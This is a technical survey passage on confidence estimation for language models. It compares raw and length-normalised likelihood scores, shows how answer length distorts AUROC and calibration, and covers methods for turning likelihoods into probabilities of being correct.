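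*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions typed into Google, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from a judge. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. For Llama, the average AUROC of perplexity hardly changed, at 0.715 under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under the judge. The size of the distortion thus depends on the model.

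The same paper demonstrates the length effect by duplicating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

But length did better under judge labels there than in the study by Santilli and colleagues. With five example answers in the prompt, answer length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, and for Mistral this beat perplexity, at 0.64. Wrong answers were longer, possibly because answers the judge labelled as refusals counted as wrong, and declining to answer usually takes more words than giving a name. A prompt that asks for a full sentence every time also leaves less room for length to vary. So length can carry information about short answers, even though it ranked last in one study.

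### Limits of judges, and what to do about them

A judge model's verdict can depend on which model is used, how the instruction is worded and the random sampling of its output. A judge can also share errors with a confidence signal, most obviously when the same language model provides both. Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing any judge with human labels before using it on a new task. Their evidence covers only questions with a single short answer.

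Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher can gain by picking a convenient correctness function. They counted how often each signal ranked among the top three, first with an average over several judges and then with whichever correctness function suited that signal best:

| Signal | Average of judges | Most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| NLL of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
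| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

Of the fourteen signals tested, only TokenSAR gained nothing. Researchers can therefore make almost any method look strong by trying several correctness functions and reporting only one.

Their remedy is to use several judge models and instructions, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, which gives a margin of about 0.08 either way. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Judging cost around $40 for all their experiments. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

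They also recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must satisfy formal constraints. On the constrained texts, the judges' rankings of the signals mostly did not match the rankings from exact checks unless the instruction was adapted to the task. A response can differ completely from the reference and still meet every constraint.

To combine the results, they use the Elo rating from chess. Each pairing of a model with a dataset counts as a match between two signals, and the signal with the higher AUROC wins. A signal rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. The rating ignores margins, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

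### When length is real evidence

Better labels remove a false link between length and correctness, but reasoning models often have a real one, in that wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested trace length as a confidence signal on models built from Qwen2.5, using ten question sets. The signal was weak before reasoning training and useful afterwards. For OpenThinker2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728.

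Sequence probability did slightly better, at 0.744, and led on all ten question sets by 0.006 to 0.034. This is a small lead for a score that needs every token's probability. If the score covers the trace, the number of tokens may also explain much of its success.

The link could reflect how difficult the questions are. Devic and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort about 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's grades may not match what the tested model finds hard, so difficulty could still explain part of the effect.

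Another possible cause is GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. It divides the training signal for each response by the response's length, so a wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token if it is long. Devic and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out this division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division isn't necessary for the effect. Both gains are small, though, and two of the ten question sets account for about two thirds of the variant's gain.

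They favour an explanation based on "forking tokens", words like "maybe" and "wait" at which the next-token entropy tends to be high. Counting occurrences of the 50 highest-entropy tokens in OpenThinker2's traces gave an AUROC of 0.738, and the count closely tracked trace length. A long trace may therefore mean that the model reached many points where it could have continued differently.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes the claim that reasoning training makes length informative. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models tested. The average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, which makes the result more convincing. The two findings can be reconciled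 if the usefulness of length depends on how much it varies. A model without reasoning training writes out its steps for a mathematics problem, but has less reason to do so for a factual question.

In the same study, length was also a weaker signal on benchmarks other than the one it had been fitted to, where its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220. The relationship can also reverse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models did slightly better with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an F1 score of 0.50 in the quarter of cases with the shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. The correlations were weak, and significant for only two models. Devic and colleagues add that length works poorly when a model gets most questions wrong, and that they tested only models derived from Qwen.

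### Comparing traces of similar length

If response length predicts whether an answer is correct, a confidence signal can score well just by tracking length. Braun and colleagues tested how much of a signal's performance remains when length is held roughly constant. They used three reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

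For each model, benchmark and sampling run, they sorted the responses by token count and cut the list into ten bins of about equal size. They computed the AUROC within each bin and averaged the ten values, weighted by the number of responses:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{binned}} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{AUROC}_b.$$

Binning by length compares each right answer only with wrong answers of similar length. Suppose 90 of 100 short responses are right, but only 50 of 100 long ones are. A signal that gives every short response one score and every long response a lower one has an AUROC of 0.74 over all 200 responses. Its binned AUROC is 0.5, because all the responses within each group have the same score. Binning changes which responses the test compares but leaves their scores unchanged, whereas subtracting a fitted length trend changes the scores.

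The averages over the three models and four benchmarks were:

| Signal | AUROC | Change within bins |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| Mean NLL | 0.669 | −0.016 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | −0.050 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | −0.018 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | −0.094 |

Over all responses, trace length alone did as well as mean NLL. Within length bins, trace length fell to 0.524 while mean NLL kept 0.653, so the success of mean NLL here is not a side effect of length. TokUR reruns the model with small random changes to its weights and adds up the resulting uncertainty over the tokens. It scored highest over all responses but lost much more than mean NLL within bins, as one would expect of a sum, which tends to grow with length.

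Braun and colleagues don't include raw sequence likelihood, the most familiar sum, in this comparison. They do report an AUROC of 0.533 for a signal called "MSP", but they use the abbreviation for maximum softmax probability, which they compute from the first generated token only. Santilli and colleagues and Ielanskyi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for maximum sequence probability. The poor result for MSP here therefore doesn't show how well the probability of the whole response works as a confidence signal.

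DeepConf, a score for reasoning traces, averages token confidence over a sliding window and takes the lowest average. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) points out that a trace shorter than the window has only one average, so its score is the mean over the whole trace. With a window of 2,048 tokens, this applied to 44% of the answered traces on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K. A test on such data therefore compares two different measures under the same name, the mean for short traces and the lowest window average for long ones. Braun and colleagues avoid this problem by using a version that averages over the whole response.

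A signal with a low binned AUROC can still be useful. A deployed system receives traces of every length, and if long ones are wrong more often, it can use length to help identify errors. The ordinary AUROC is the better guide to how a signal will perform in deployment, provided the new questions resemble those in the test. Binning also holds constant anything that varies with length, such as difficulty, so a signal that responded to difficulty and not to length would still have a somewhat lower AUROC after binning.

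The bins can also contain few wrong answers. Gemma 4 got 89% of its MMLU-Pro questions right, which leaves about 110 wrong answers in 1,000, or 11 per bin on average. AUROC is undefined for a bin with no wrong answers.

Binning also can't show how lengthening a response would change its score. Braun and colleagues tested this with 24 short factual questions and Gemma 4. They kept the question and answer fixed and filled the reasoning block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, ..."). At every length, they checked that the model would still give the same answer. The summed NLL rose with the padding. The mean NLL fell towards the very low value of the counting tokens, so the padded responses looked more certain even though the answer was the same. On ordinary traces, mean NLL's success barely depended on length, but anyone who can lengthen a trace with predictable text can still raise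 the confidence it assigns.

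## Raw or normalised: the arguments and the measurements

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise likelihood by length when using it to judge a model's own answers. Malinin and Gales recommend normalising, and the normalised score did better in nearly all their tests. Aichberger and colleagues recommend the raw likelihood of a single answer, which did better than the normalised version in all their tests. Both sets of results can be right, because the two groups used different tasks and graded the outputs differently.

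### Speech recognition and translation

Malinin and Gales justified dividing by length on the grounds that entropy adds up over the tokens of a response. Their 2020 tests used specialised speech recognition and translation systems, not large language models. They trained six copies of the speech system and ten of the translation system, and averaged the copies' probabilities. Their best-performing score, a "joint-sequence" estimate of entropy, is the NLL when computed from one output, so the comparison is between raw NLL and mean NLL per token.

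To compute the PRR, they replaced the most uncertain outputs with human reference texts, a few at a time, and measured how fast the average quality rose:

| Test set | Raw NLL | Mean NLL per token |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 0.563 | 0.685 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 0.544 | 0.760 |
| Meetings (AMI) | 0.266 | 0.668 |
| English–German news (newstest14) | 0.307 | 0.466 |

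The gain was largest on the meetings, where the system got about half of the words wrong.

Malinin and Gales graded transcripts in a way that favours the normalised score. They used word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. This is an average over words, so an average over tokens is a natural match for it. Suppose one transcript has 2 errors in 4 words and an NLL of 3, and another has 4 errors in 40 words and an NLL of 12. Their error rates are 50% and 10%, but the raw score ranks the long transcript as worse. With one token per word, the mean NLLs are 0.75 and 0.30, which rank the short transcript as worse, as the error rates do. BLEU, their measure for translations, is also based on proportions of matching words. If the aim were to find transcripts with at least one error, both transcripts in the example would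 count as wrong, and long transcripts would usually be riskier.

Malinin and Gales also tested whether the scores could detect unsuitable input, meaning text unlike the English news that the translation system normally receives. Here AUROC is the chance that an unsuitable sentence gets a higher uncertainty score than a normal one. The joint-sequence score, now averaged over the five best translations of each sentence, gave these results:

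| Unsuitable input | Raw | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken English | 0.555 | 0.741 |
| English with the words in random order | 0.687 | 0.827 |
| German | 0.371 | 0.349 |
| French | 0.509 | 0.217 |

The system tended to copy French and German sentences into its output with high confidence, so it looked more certain about them than about English. Leaving out length normalisation improved the AUROC for French a lot, but only to chance level. A score that measures how much the ten models disagree detected French much better, and it also did better without normalisation (0.877 against 0.796).

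Malinin and Gales think long sentences are the likely reason. A longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that the system fails to copy, and the models disagree strongly about such tokens. Averaging hides this disagreement among the successfully copied tokens, just as it hides a doubtful name in a long answer. They call French the only exception, but their entropy scores for German were also slightly better without normalisation.

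### How the zero-one score leads to raw probability

Aichberger and colleagues (2024) start from scoring rules, which grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule $S(p, y')$ compares the forecast distribution $p$ with the output $y'$ that occurs, and a lower score is better. The rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution.

To measure a model's uncertainty about a prompt, they draw outputs from the model and grade the model's own distribution against them. The uncertainty is the average score:

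$$U(x) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\; S(p, y').$$

The usual choice is the logarithmic score, $S = -\log p(y' \mid x)$. It turns $U$ into the entropy of the whole distribution over outputs, which a program can only estimate by sampling. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score instead. It is 0 if $y'$ is the model's most probable output $y^*$ and 1 if it is anything else. Every term except the one for $y^*$ then contributes its full probability, so

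$$U(x) = \sum_{y' \neq y^*} p(y' \mid x) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

For the question about *Emma*, the most probable output was "The author is Jane Austen", with probability 0.41, so the uncertainty is 0.59. Ranking prompts by $1 - p(y^* \mid x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$, the raw NLL of the most probable output. Vashurin and colleagues include the same quantity as the simplest baseline in their LM-Polygraph benchmark, so Aichberger and colleagues' contribution is the derivation.

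The derivation gives a reason to use raw probability but doesn't prove that it is the best choice. Both scoring rules are proper, and Aichberger and colleagues accept that any proper rule could serve. The zero-one score is also a weak test of a forecast, because every distribution with the right top output gets the same average score, whatever its other probabilities. The derivation does show that dividing by length is an extra step that neither rule produces. The logarithmic score leads to the entropy of complete outputs, not entropy per token.

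The formula covers only the uncertainty in the model's own distribution. The full version adds a term for the possibility that the training data would have supported a different model with different answers. Aichberger and colleagues, like most researchers in the area, omit this term because estimating it would mean considering every plausible setting of billions of parameters.

They also argue that the top output is easier to estimate than the entropy. Suppose that outputs within 0.5 of the highest log-likelihood have a combined probability of 30%. By their formula, 10 samples are enough to include one of them with 95% certainty. If log-likelihoods vary over a range of 10, the corresponding formula for estimating the entropy to within 0.5 gives 738 samples. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so fewer may be enough in practice. This argument supports scoring one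 output instead of averaging over many, but it is irrelevant to whether the score should be divided by length.

### The greedy approximation

Finding the most probable output exactly takes too long, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer in its place. They call the result G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the raw NLL of the greedy answer. No output is more probable than $y^*$, so G-NLL is never lower than the value it approximates, and any error makes the model look less certain than it is. In the earlier example, where greedy decoding found a response with probability 0.25 and missed one with probability 0.36, G-NLL is 1.39 instead of 1.02.

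They measured the error on random distributions with the typical shape of a language model's, using vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and outputs of two to four tokens, which is small enough to list every output. Greedy decoding found the most probable output in every setting but one, which needed a beam of two. However, all outputs in a setting had the same length, so the test excluded cases where a short output is more probable than a longer one. In real models, the most probable output can for this reason be empty, and its probability would reveal little about an answer.

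With real models, the approximation looks good for short answers. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, beam search gave slightly better results than greedy decoding, and the NLL of a sampled answer gave much worse ones. When Aichberger and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with a beam of five in all their tests, the average AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.777 for short phrases but fell from 0.617 to 0.572 for full sentences, with a drop for all six models. The beam also changed the answers themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the confidence score. Still, if G-NLL worked because of closeness to $y^*$, a better search should not have made it worse.

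### Results with and without normalisation

The main experiments used six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which is not a transformer. The questions came from TriviaQA (over 3,000), NQ-Open (over 3,600) and SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems (over 300). Each model answered every question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. Aichberger and colleagues don't report how many tokens the answers had.

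They marked short phrases in two ways, by word-overlap F1 with a pass mark of 0.5 and by the verdict of Llama 3.1 70B. They marked full sentences only with Llama. These three kinds of marking and six models give 18 comparisons, each averaged over the three question sets. G-NLL had a higher AUROC than its length-normalised version in all 18, by 0.004 to 0.015 for short phrases and by 0.023 to 0.120 for full sentences.

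The same experiments include two scores that use ten sampled answers instead of one greedy answer. One is the average NLL of the samples, an estimate of the entropy, and the other is semantic entropy. Here are the mean AUROCs over the six models for all three:

| Score | Short, raw | Short, normalised | Sentence, raw | Sentence, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of the greedy answer | 0.773 | 0.764 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
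| Average NLL of ten samples | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.748 | 0.759 | 0.574 | 0.591 |

Normalising made the greedy score worse, but it improved both sampling scores for short phrases with every model, and also improved semantic entropy for sentences. One likely reason is that a single long sample can dominate a raw average. If nine samples have an NLL of 1 and the tenth runs to 60 tokens at 0.3 each, the average is 2.7, although the model gave nearly the same short answer nine times out of ten. Dividing each sample's NLL by its length removes most of this effect. Malinin and Gales's argument concerned averages of this kind, so these results partly support both groups.

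G-NLL was the best score in 13 of the 18 settings, including 10 of the 12 with short phrases, even though it needs only one answer instead of ten. The practical gain was modest. With the least certain 20% of answers discarded, average accuracy was 72.9% for G-NLL and 72.0% for the normalised average NLL of ten samples.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that normalising does harm because it dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens. Part of the raw score's lead may instead come from length itself. With short phrases, the lead averaged 0.011 under word-overlap labels, which tend to penalise long answers, and 0.006 under the judge's labels. With full sentences, if wrong answers really are longer than right ones, the raw score benefits from the difference in length even when a judge labels the answers.

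The later study by Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three G-NLL authors, also ranked raw NLL above perplexity, but answer length alone did nearly as well. Only a comparison within length bins would show how much of raw NLL's lead comes from length.

### Questions with many right wordings

The zero-one score treats every string except the most probable one as a miss, even one with the same meaning. This works for the arithmetic problems in SVAMP when the answer is a bare number, but less well for the question about *Emma*, because the model splits its probability for the right author between two wordings. G-NLL would give the wrong year of Austen's death a lower uncertainty (0.40) than the right author (0.59). Vashurin and colleagues object more generally that uncertainty about wording should usually not count if the meaning is the same.

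Aichberger and colleagues work out a version that meets this objection. It replaces the most probable string with the most probable meaning, $c^*$:

$$U(x) = 1 - p(c^* \mid x).$$

Adding the probabilities of both wordings gives 0.20 for the author, against 0.40 for the year, which is the right order. But a program can't get the probability of a meaning from one answer. It has to sample several texts and group them by meaning, which removes G-NLL's main advantage. The researchers leave open whether there is an approximation that takes little compute.

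Dividing by length is an unreliable substitute. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so their probability is split more ways, and normalising offsets some of the loss. But if "1816" is one token followed by the end token, its geometric mean is 0.77, between the 0.86 of the full sentence about Austen and the 0.73 of her bare name. The model's choice of wording then determines whether the right author ranks above the wrong year.

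The problem gets worse with length, so results for short answers may not carry over to long ones. In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, the AUROC of G-NLL fell from 0.773 for short phrases to 0.617 for sentences. For sentence answers to NQ-Open it was 0.552, close to guessing. They still expect performance on questions to indicate performance on summaries, citing earlier work that checked biographies by splitting them into separate questions. That work supports scoring each claim separately, but not using the raw likelihood of a whole paragraph, which would depend heavily on length.

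### A test on questions about images

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, compare raw and normalised probability inside a larger score. Their method, also called UMPIRE, is for models that accept images, sound or video as well as text. It samples $k$ answers and adds two terms:

$$V = U_{\text{spread}} + \frac{\alpha}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i).$$

The first term measures how widely the answers spread out in the model's internal representation of meaning. The second is the average of 1 minus each answer's probability $p_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The second term estimates the chance that two sampled answers differ in wording, but only if the probabilities are raw rather than normalised.

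They tested both versions on five sets of questions about images with short answers. The AUROCs were:

| Questions | Raw | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| AdVQA | 0.787 | 0.779 |
| OKVQA | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| MathVista | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.802 | 0.792 |

The largest difference is 0.010, and calibration showed no consistent trend either. The first term may hide part of the effect, because it stays the same whichever probability is used in the second. In a separate test on 3,000 VQAv2 questions, the spread of meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.863, against 0.876 for the full score, so making the second term worse could have only a small effect on the full score.

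For long answers, Lau and colleagues recommend the normalised probability because the raw one becomes vanishingly small. They tested UMPIRE with the normalised probability on visual reasoning problems whose responses averaged 1,740 tokens. It had AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.740 on two problem sets, compared with 0.724 and 0.725 for the best alternative. They don't report results with the raw probability on these problems, so the results don't show how much normalising contributed.

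Their reason for the advice applies to UMPIRE's formula, not to likelihood scores in general. If 1,740 tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the raw probability is about $10^{-39}$. At such lengths $1 - p_i$ is effectively 1 for every answer, so the second term carries no information. The raw NLL of such an answer is about 89 and still varies between answers, but for long answers most of that variation reflects length.

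### What explains the disagreement

Raw and normalised scores fail under different conditions. In the invented pairs below, each answer has one name that decides whether it is right, and the other tokens are connecting words:

| Answer | Tokens | Name | Other tokens | Raw NLL | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, right | 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Pair 1, wrong | 30 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.59 | 0.09 |
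| Pair 2, right | 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.21 | 0.11 |
| Pair 2, wrong | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.25 | 0.33 |

In pair 1, only the raw score correctly ranks the right answer as more certain, because the connecting words are so predictable that they add almost nothing to the sum but lower the average. In pair 2, only the mean is correct, because 39 moderately predictable words together add more to the sum than one doubtful name. A single token at probability 0.10 adds as much to the raw NLL as about 229 tokens at 0.99, but only about 22 at 0.90.

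Raw likelihood should therefore do best when answers are short or the wording around the key fact is nearly certain, and when a marker grades each answer as right or wrong. The short-phrase tests of G-NLL fit this description, but even there the advantage is small, and it isn't universal. In the tests of contextualized sequence likelihood by Lin and colleagues, the raw score was slightly ahead of the normalised one on TriviaQA but behind it on CoQA and Natural Questions. For short answers, an engineer can compute both with negligible extra computation and keep whichever works better on a few hundred marked examples.

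Normalised likelihood should work best when outputs vary widely in length, most of their words matter, and quality is a matter of degree. Speech transcripts and translations meet these conditions, which is why Malinin and Gales found such large gains. Normalised likelihood is also the safer choice when a score averages over several sampled answers.

Sentence-length answers to factual questions fall between these cases. The raw score does better on them in Aichberger and colleagues' results, but its AUROC of 0.617 is weak, and some of that may come from length. Lau and colleagues mention another option for long responses, scoring only the part that contains the final answer. When a single phrase determines whether the response is right, this removes most of the connecting words that make both scores less reliable. It doesn't help with summaries or essays, which have no such phrase, and after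 a long reasoning trace it may mostly measure whether the model copied its own conclusion.

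## Turning a likelihood score into a probability of being correct

Neither the raw nor the normalised likelihood of an answer is the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer in which one token is the name that decides whether the answer is right, and the other 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 each:

| Probability of the name | Raw sequence probability | Geometric mean |
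|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0056 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.93 |

The raw probability is the chance of this exact wording, so it is near zero even if the name is right. The geometric mean is above 0.9 even when the model is guessing the name. Real outputs can also have a high mean and be wrong. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines of programs. When the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities was above 0.90, only 52% of the lines passed the programs' tests.

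### Fitting a curve to marked answers

The usual remedy is to check how often answers with a given score have been right. An engineer runs the model on a set of held-out questions, marks the answers, and fits a curve from score to accuracy. The simplest curve comes from binning. Here are invented results for 1,000 answers:

| Geometric mean | Answers | Right | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.80 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
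| 0.80 to 0.90 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| above 0.95 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |

A new answer with a geometric mean of 0.91 or 0.93 gets a confidence of 0.70, while one just below 0.90 gets 0.40.

Platt scaling avoids these jumps by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the score. For answers like those in the table, reasonable values would be $a = 18.5$ and $b = -16.2$, which turn scores of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.95 into confidences of 0.20, 0.73 and 0.80. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the method to length-normalised likelihood. For the raw score, the log-likelihood is a better input than the probability, since the probabilities of long answers are all close to zero.

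Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Where the data break this rule, the method merges neighbouring groups of scores. For example, if 60% of the answers in one group are right but only 50% in the next group up, and the groups are equally large, both get a probability of 55%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. Spiess and colleagues chose Platt scaling because some of their datasets had only a few hundred examples. Even Platt scaling sometimes needed more than 64 marked examples before it helped, and it kept improving with more examples into the hundreds.

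With enough data, the choice of curve may matter little. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error by about 90%, to 0.064 for the average token probability of the answer and 0.065 for the product. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.091 and 0.045, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither curve was clearly better.

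Some studies rescale the score without using any marks. Hobelsberger and colleagues gave a confidence of 1 to the answer with the lowest NLL in the test set and 0 to any answer at or above the 98th percentile. If the lowest NLL is 0, an answer with an NLL of 2 gets 0.80 when the 98th percentile is 10, but 0.60 when it is 5. The confidence therefore depends on which other answers are in the test. Besides SQuAD, they tested the method on three sets of 500 questions:

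| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79% | 59% | 0.203 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 65% | 0.147 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 69% | 65% | 0.104 | 0.838 |

The method does not guarantee that average confidence will match accuracy. Average confidence was close to accuracy on two of the sets but 20 points too low on the third.

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues compared binned and isotonic curves, which are fitted to response quality, with two rescalings that ignore quality. They fitted the curves on the combined training questions of their datasets. One rescaling stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, and the other replaces each score with its rank among earlier responses. For almost every score they tested, the fitted curves gave confidences closer to the actual quality of the responses than the rescalings did.

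### What a rising curve leaves unchanged

A curve that always rises changes the scores but keeps their order, so it cannot correct a bad ranking. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two programs meant to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B gives a higher probability to the wrong program, which checks the odd positions instead, so any rising curve would also give that program the higher confidence.

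Vashurin and colleagues confirmed that isotonic curves changed the PRR of likelihood scores by at most 0.001. Binning can change the order of the scores, because it creates ties and doesn't require accuracy to rise from one bin to the next. Binning raised the PRR of raw sequence probability by 0.041 and lowered that of perplexity by 0.016. They recommend isotonic regression because it improves calibration without risking changes this large.

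A low ECE after rescaling can also be misleading. If a score is useless, the fitted curve is flat and gives every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence, which brings the ECE to zero. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". To detect it, they use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then compare it with the Brier score of a flat confidence equal to the overall accuracy $r$:

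$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{r(1-r)}.$$

A confidence score that is the same for every answer has a skill of 0, and a perfect one has a skill of 1. Small values can still be useful, since the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

After each score is rescaled with its own curve, the methods differ mostly in how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* reports that rescaling brought every method's ECE down to 0.020 or less. Brier scores, where lower is better, still ranged from 0.09 for a specially trained confidence model to 0.15 for the language model's own stated confidence. Token log-probability scored 0.10.

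### Results on code and code summaries

Spiess and colleagues tested three models on completing lines, writing whole functions and repairing bugs. They compared the product of the token probabilities, their arithmetic mean and the length of the output in characters. They fitted each Platt curve on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating until every example had been in the test part. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on lines and on two sets of functions, HumanEval and MBPP:

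| Task and share passing the tests | Score | ECE before | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, 33% | product | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| | mean | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| | length | 0.46 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval, 65% | product | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| | mean | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| | length | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| MBPP, 72% | product | 0.71 | −2.50 | 0.07 |
| | mean | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
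| | length | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

For whole functions, the product's ECE before rescaling almost equals the share of functions that passed, as it would if nearly every product were close to zero. After rescaling, the product was the most useful of the three scores for functions. But with Codex, an older OpenAI model for code, the mean had higher skill on both sets, at 0.14 and 0.12 against 0.11 and 0.06 for the product. Length had a skill of at most 0.01 for every model and task, so the product's success was probably not just a length effect. For bug repair, neither likelihood score had a skill above 0.05.

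Across all scores, including some from asking the model about its own code, the average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Part of that improvement comes from bucket collapse. Among scores with a skill of at least 0.05 after rescaling, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, studied one-sentence summaries of code. They counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to the programmer's own, and used human ratings to set the similarity threshold. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was consistently better calibrated than the arithmetic mean, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to very probable tokens. Spiess and colleagues found the same small but consistent advantage for the geometric mean.

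Before rescaling, even the geometric mean was far too high. Only 13% to 26% of the summaries were correct, depending on the model and programming language, and the ECE ranged from 0.31 to 0.68. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to between 0.01 and 0.03. On Python code, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 70B both ended with an ECE of 0.01, but their skill scores were 0.03 and 0.11. GPT-3.5's rescaled score was therefore almost perfectly calibrated but not much more informative than giving every summary a confidence of 0.13.

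### New lengths and new tasks

Virk and colleagues always tested their curves on code from projects not used to fit them, so the results should carry over to new projects. Applying a curve to a different task is riskier. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve to the product on single lines and applied it to whole functions, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

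Length is a likely cause. If every token has a probability of 0.97, the product is 0.74 for a 10-token line and 0.05 for a 100-token function. A curve fitted to lines would give the function almost no chance of being correct. The tasks also differed in difficulty. GPT-3.5 got about a third of the lines right, but about two thirds or more of the functions. A curve for another score, based on asking the model whether its code was correct, transferred well between the two sets of functions, and its skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

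Normalising doesn't remove the problem. Virk and colleagues found that later tokens in a summary were overconfident, while earlier ones were better calibrated. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long answers made up of separately checkable parts, where the ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to more than 0.5 near the end.

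The steepness of the curve may also need to change with length. In the LM-Polygraph results, raw sequence probability and perplexity both had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for outputs of more than 210. A high score should raise confidence less when the score is less informative. Long and short outputs came largely from different tasks, though, so length may not be the only reason for the drop in PRR.

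One solution is to give the curve the length $L$ as a second input, alongside the log-likelihood $\ell$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ell + c\ln(1+L) + b)}}.$$

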